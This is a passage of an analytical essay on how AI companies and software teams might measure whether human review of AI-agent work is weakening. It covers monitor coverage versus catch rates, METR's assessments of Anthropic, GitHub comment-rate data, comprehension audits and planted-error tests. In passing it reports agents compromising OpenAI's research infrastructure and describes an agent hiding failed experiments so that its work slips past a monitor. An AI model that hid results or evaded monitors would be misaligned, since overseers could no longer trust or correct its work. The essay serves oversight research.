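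A catch rate is better evidence of whether review works. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, reports figures that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. People approved 97% of requests and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. These figures show that people can approve nearly every request while missing most of the dangerous commands. The 13.6% is not an estimate of how well Anthropic reviews its code, because paid testers have less reason to be careful than engineers looking after their own company's code, and a permission request is much smaller than a pull request.

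### Reverts at Anthropic

Data on what happens to work after it is accepted could show whether the work is better or people are paying less attention when they review it, and Anthropic has released a little of this data. Its workforce study followed 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who didn't. According to the Korean summary, adopters added much more code, and people deleted or reverted agent-written code as often as human-written code.

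This is the closest thing to a published revert rate from either company, and it is better evidence of quality than staff opinion. It counts against the idea that Claude's code is much worse than the engineers' own. But the study cautions that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Agents and people may also do different kinds of work. If people now write by hand only the code that is too difficult for an agent, their code should need reverting more often, and an equal rate would mean that agents do worse than people would on the same tasks.

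An equal rate for agents and people also can't show whether review has weakened, because tired reviewers may miss more bugs in everyone's code. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare revert rates over time and between changes that received different amounts of review. Volume also matters for users. Commits per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level, so if people still revert the same share, each engineer's work now leads to about five times as many reverts.

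Instead of waiting for reverts, a faster test would be to have engineers inspect a random sample of sessions that staff accepted without correction. The sample would include sessions from last year and this year, and the engineers wouldn't know which were which. In the table, 14% of the uncorrected tasks from a year ago still have defects. The engineers should find defects in about 6% of the recent ones if the work has improved, or about 29% if staff have stopped paying attention. With 200 sessions from each year, a difference that large would be hard to miss, provided the engineers search equally hard in both groups.

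### Monitoring the agents

Anthropic has also begun to measure how well it oversees agents while they work. According to Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company released three metrics on 17 September 2026 that it hopes other AI companies will adopt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them, and how the company divides its computing power.

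A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. That month, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used platform alone.

The oversight measures are coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (how long review takes) and the escalation rate (how often a case calls for a stronger response). Coverage was 100%. The system blocked one in 50,000 actions (0.002%), and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

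Full coverage is a real achievement with so many agents, but it doesn't show how much the monitors catch, just as a signature on every pull request doesn't show how well the code was reviewed. Suppose agents take ten million actions and the system blocks 200, all of them harmful. The blocking rate is 0.002% however many harmful actions there were, but the monitors caught 80% of them if there were 250 in total and only 10% if there were 2,000.

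A fall in that rate would be as ambiguous as a fall in corrections. The 50 human reviews a week could mean that little goes wrong or that the monitors refer very little to people. Park lists what outsiders would need to verify the oversight figures, including the rate at which the monitors detect known misbehaviour and independent third-party attempts to get past them. These two items would provide the missing catch rate.

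Even a good catch rate for harmful actions would measure only part of review. An agent can leave six failed experiments out of an analysis without running a forbidden command, so a monitor for dangerous behaviour may let the work through.

### What METR could add

METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, although it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

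That estimate rests mainly on benchmark scores, so it does not measure code quality or review. It is relevant to how much oversight is needed, because if a company does two years' worth of research in one, people have half as long to notice a flawed result before the next project builds on it.

Readers can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a fair reason to withhold research methods but a much weaker reason to withhold a revert rate.

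METR published another review of Anthropic that October, on the risk of AI systems acting against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is less useful here because it draws only on the company's internal risk report, and evaluators would need the underlying records to compare defects with levels of review.

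In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees' use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. It seems sensible to treat staff opinions about whether Claude's code is as good as their own with the same caution.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company and let them verify metrics such as its oversight figures. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could also re-inspect a random sample of accepted changes, which would test Anthropic's review without revealing how it trains its models.

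### What makes the companies stop

Neither company appears to have set a correction rate, revert rate or number of missed bugs at which it would slow down. OpenAI promises to respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by "slowing or stopping" development or deployment, but it doesn't link that promise to any of its figures on success or intervention.

OpenAI has stopped work for other reasons. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted a model called Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A slow decline in the quality of review would not have triggered any of these decisions.

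Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Companies and their evaluators can thus disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the company set it in advance. A company with no threshold for review quality has even more room to explain away bad numbers.

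A threshold for corrections before acceptance would be a poor choice, because the companies couldn't say whether a rise or a fall was dangerous. If OpenAI promised to act when researchers intervened in more than 60% of long tasks, it would be penalising them for paying attention. A minimum catch rate for planted errors would make more sense, because a fall in that rate would mean review had got worse, as long as the errors stayed equally hard to spot.

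## Measuring reviewers' workload and attention before errors surface

A bug or a bad citation may take months to surface, but a company can immediately measure how much work its reviewers have and how they respond to it. These leading indicators could give early warning of weak review, though not many companies seem to use them. Kerner reports that in LeadDev's November 2026 survey, sponsored by the AI code review company CodeRabbit, 24% of respondents said their organisations tracked no code review metrics. Only 22% said theirs tracked escaped defects, while 30% said theirs tracked how much AI they used.

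### Five signs of strain

The simplest measure of workload is the number of outputs per reviewer. Half of LeadDev's respondents said each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests than before AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. But a count of pull requests can understate the load, since 67% also said pull requests had grown larger. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from the analytics company DX, cites figures from Meta, where changes per developer rose by 51% over a year and lines of code per change by 106%. If both figures cover the same changes, the amount of code per developer roughly tripled (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1), although the number of changes rose by only about half.

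Measured workload also depends on who counts as a reviewer. A firm that counts AI tools as reviewers will report a lighter load per reviewer, but in the survey of 2,590 developers in *Level Up!*, those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

Review time per unit of work should fall when reviewers rush. The choice of unit matters, because a reviewer who spends half an hour on a 300-line change and later half an hour on a 600-line one has spent the same time per change but half as much per line. Time can also fall for good reasons, such as clearer code or more routine changes. Most firms can't measure review time directly because their logs combine reading with waiting, and waiting probably accounts for most of the increase in approval times after firms adopt AI. In the LeadDev survey, 38% said review cycles had slowed and 25% said they had sped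 up, but neither figure measures reading time.

A rising share of work accepted without review may be a deliberate policy, although it looks like the clearest warning. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, the company sends that person's work to a human reviewer until their record improves. Such a firm could leave a high share of its work unreviewed and still check the changes that matter.

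A low share of unreviewed work can be just as misleading. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests.

Comment rates measure what reviewers do more directly, but like corrections before acceptance, they fall both when code improves and when people stop objecting to bad code. The two can happen together. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work becomes more complex. A drop on complex work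 would be more worrying because careful reviewers should find more to question there.

Queue length, the number of changes waiting for review, shows whether changes are arriving faster than reviewers can handle them. Suppose 100 changes arrive each day and reviewers can read 80 of them properly. After 20 working days, 400 will be waiting. If reviewers then start approving 20 changes a day without reading them, the queue stops growing, so the measure seems to improve while review gets worse. Houck reports that some large groups at Meta have thousands of pending reviews, which suggests that reviewers there are not simply approving everything.

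### Fewer comments per line at 224 organisations

Bodkin and colleagues measured two of these indicators, the share of changes that a human reviewed and the comment rate, in open-source AI projects on GitHub. They covered 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. The data include 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, and counted reviews and comments over eight weeks for every pull request so that older ones didn't have more time to receive them.

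The study detected AI use from the same kinds of traces as the AIDev dataset, such as branch names and agents' accounts, and from signatures that AI tools leave in commits. These traces appeared in no pull requests in early 2024 and in 17% by the second quarter of 2026. The 17% is a minimum for AI use because some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging erase it, so the group without detected AI use also contains some AI-written code.

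The study left out organisations with almost no visible AI use because their tools or policies were probably hiding it. It also left out reviews by bots and by the author of the change. It put 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter into a separate group, called fleet operators because they seem to use automation to submit work in bulk.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a human, early 2024 | Reviewed by a human, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
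|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 1.35–2.23 | 0.80 |

For changes without detected AI use, the share that a human reviewed stayed near 80% throughout, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. There was no earlier AI-assisted work to compare AI-assisted changes with, so they were measured against that same rate, and their comments were at 36% of it. Both falls are well outside the margin of error. Among the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, the figures were 52% and 36%, so new projects joining the sample don't explain the falls.

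The differences in review rates are less robust. The gap between 71% and 79% disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of pull requests, which suggests that a few very busy projects produce it. Among the projects active throughout, humans reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026, not 20%.

Larger pull requests account for more than half of the fall in comments per thousand lines. The study's figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603. Comments per pull request fell by 24%, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while comments per thousand lines fell by 54%. AI-assisted pull requests were larger still, at about 772 lines, and drew 1.11 comments each.

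Whether this means less attention depends partly on what the extra lines were. The study counts generated files and copied libraries, which a careful reviewer might skip. If the extra lines needed as much scrutiny as the old ones, reviewers were probably giving each line less attention. But AI reviewers may have raised some of the obvious problems first, or the code may have had fewer of them. Some discussion may also have moved to chat or to written review summaries, neither of which the study counts.

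Timing is another reason for caution. By October 2025, comments on changes without detected AI use had already fallen to 72% of the early-2024 rate, although AI tools left traces in only a few per cent of pull requests that quarter. Either a lot of AI use was hidden or something else had changed how people reviewed code.

Bodkin and colleagues describe the decline as "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. They cite a 2014 study in which participation in review predicted defects after release, but Krutauz and colleagues re-examined that link and found it unstable. To test the link for AI-assisted work, a company would have to check whether changes with few comments per line later had more defects than similar changes with many.

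Comment rates may also become less relevant as people stop reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They suggest that AI companies use their logs of conversations with agents to measure how specific people's instructions are, how often people question what an agent has done, and how long they spend inspecting its output. Companies have not yet tried most of these measures.

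### Asking people to explain their work

Since all these measures can be misread, Bodkin and colleagues would use them only to help choose work for a comprehension audit. In the audit, independent auditors question the people responsible for the work, much as in a thesis examination. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models, and it may consist of hundreds of pull requests. The people being questioned can use AI to find and display files during the meeting, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.

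Auditors would choose some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its comments per line have fallen. If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. When only 5% would fail, it takes 45 to reach 90%, so auditors looking for rarer problems have to rely more on warning signs.

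The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for people to learn the material from scratch. Each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process would need at least one contributor who could answer questions about it in depth. The standard for findings and analysis would be lower, and nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands. The grade would be a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure, and one critical gap would be enough to fail.

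Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose software runs experiments and automatically promotes the best version of a model for other teams to use. The team's leader explains the design well and says the software excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in their missing scores with the median from completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has. The team fails, even though someone had reviewed every pull request and review times were normal.

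After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release and require it to roll back affected releases. Contributors could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline or a worse performance review.

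No AI company has tried this yet. The proposed pilot would have no binding consequences and would include at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. Two outside auditors would spend a combined total of roughly 1,000 hours on it over about three months, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours. The auditors would grade separately at first, with a target of agreeing at least 90% of the time. The pilot would also test whether low comment rates and the other warning signs predict gaps in understanding, if it finds enough gaps to tell.

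If the audits found no gaps, the result would be hard to interpret. Even 22 passes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect the problem.

They answer several objections. People might cram for the meeting, so it comes at short notice and auditors look for written evidence that people already understood the work when it was approved. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be reluctant to fail anyone, so a regulator could require audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The people questioned might become scapegoats for systems they can't control, but the team shares responsibility for the answers and the consequences fall on the organisation.

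Some may argue that AI can review AI's work, so people no longer need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that those who want to remove people should have to prove that it is. That is reasonable for companies building the most powerful models, but it would be a burdensome rule for ordinary software.

The reply about auditors' independence is less convincing, at least for now. Few organisations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do mostly depend on its voluntary cooperation. An auditor who can halt a major release will be under much more pressure than one who only writes a report.

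Someone can also understand a piece of work and still miss its errors. In a second invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and wrongly concludes that the problem doesn't matter, but still passes the audit by explaining what happened and why. Audits can reveal that nobody understood a piece of work well enough to review it, but a company needs another test to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

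### Planting errors, as airports do

Planted errors provide that test, and airports have used them for years. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if something looks wrong. The machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional, and if it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The share of planted threats that a screener finds estimates their catch rate.

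The method seems to measure a real skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of these images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security in the airport's covert tests. An earlier, smaller study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another.

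A software company could use the same idea to estimate how many real bugs its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 100 bugs, and reviewers catch 60 of them along with 90 real ones. If the real bugs were as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 real bugs, and reviewers missed about 60.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of real bugs that reviewers catch. If they catch only 45%, the 90 bugs they found imply a total of 200, of which 110 escaped. Airports have had trouble making their planted threats realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images containing planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their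 scores will overstate how well they find real weapons. A planted bug written in a different style from the rest of the code could cause the same problem.

Scoring individual reviewers also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, which by the usual formula would take about 170 images. The images must also be difficult enough, because if nearly everyone finds more than 90% of them, the scores hardly differ.

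Airport screeners look at so many bags that testing individuals with planted errors is practical. A software engineer who reviews 20 changes a week, 3% of them with a planted bug, would need more than three years to see 100 planted bugs. A department of 50 such engineers would see 100 in a little over three weeks. Software companies should therefore use planted errors to measure teams or kinds of review, not to rank individuals.

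The tests also have to stay secret. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) told the US Senate about covert tests that local airport staff ran for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs most US airport screeners. Screeners did worse when a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, which suggested that the local results had overstated their performance. Officials already suspected that some screeners knew about the local tests in advance. This is a good reason for AI companies to have outsiders plant the errors too.

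Missing results can also bias the overall figure. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-threat data in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had turned the system off because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. If the busiest teams at a software company were the first to drop the tests, the company's average catch rate would look better than it was.

Planting errors can change reviewers' behaviour even if they don't realise the errors were planted. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert. A company that tests its reviewers for one week a year may therefore measure them when they are unusually attentive. Regular planting avoids this problem and may also improve review, but before the code goes live, the company must reliably remove every planted bug that reviewers missed.

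### When more review makes things worse

Planted errors can also show how much work reviewers can handle. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study that used planted threats at airport checkpoints. Detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A software company could compare catch rates for planted errors in light and heavy weeks, or early and late in a long session, and limit the load before the rate drops too far.

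Without such a limit, a company worried about its reviewers might send them more work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks an AI agent's actions and becomes less reliable as cases pile up. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases let more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it on people, so the simulation can't show how many cases would be too many for a real team.
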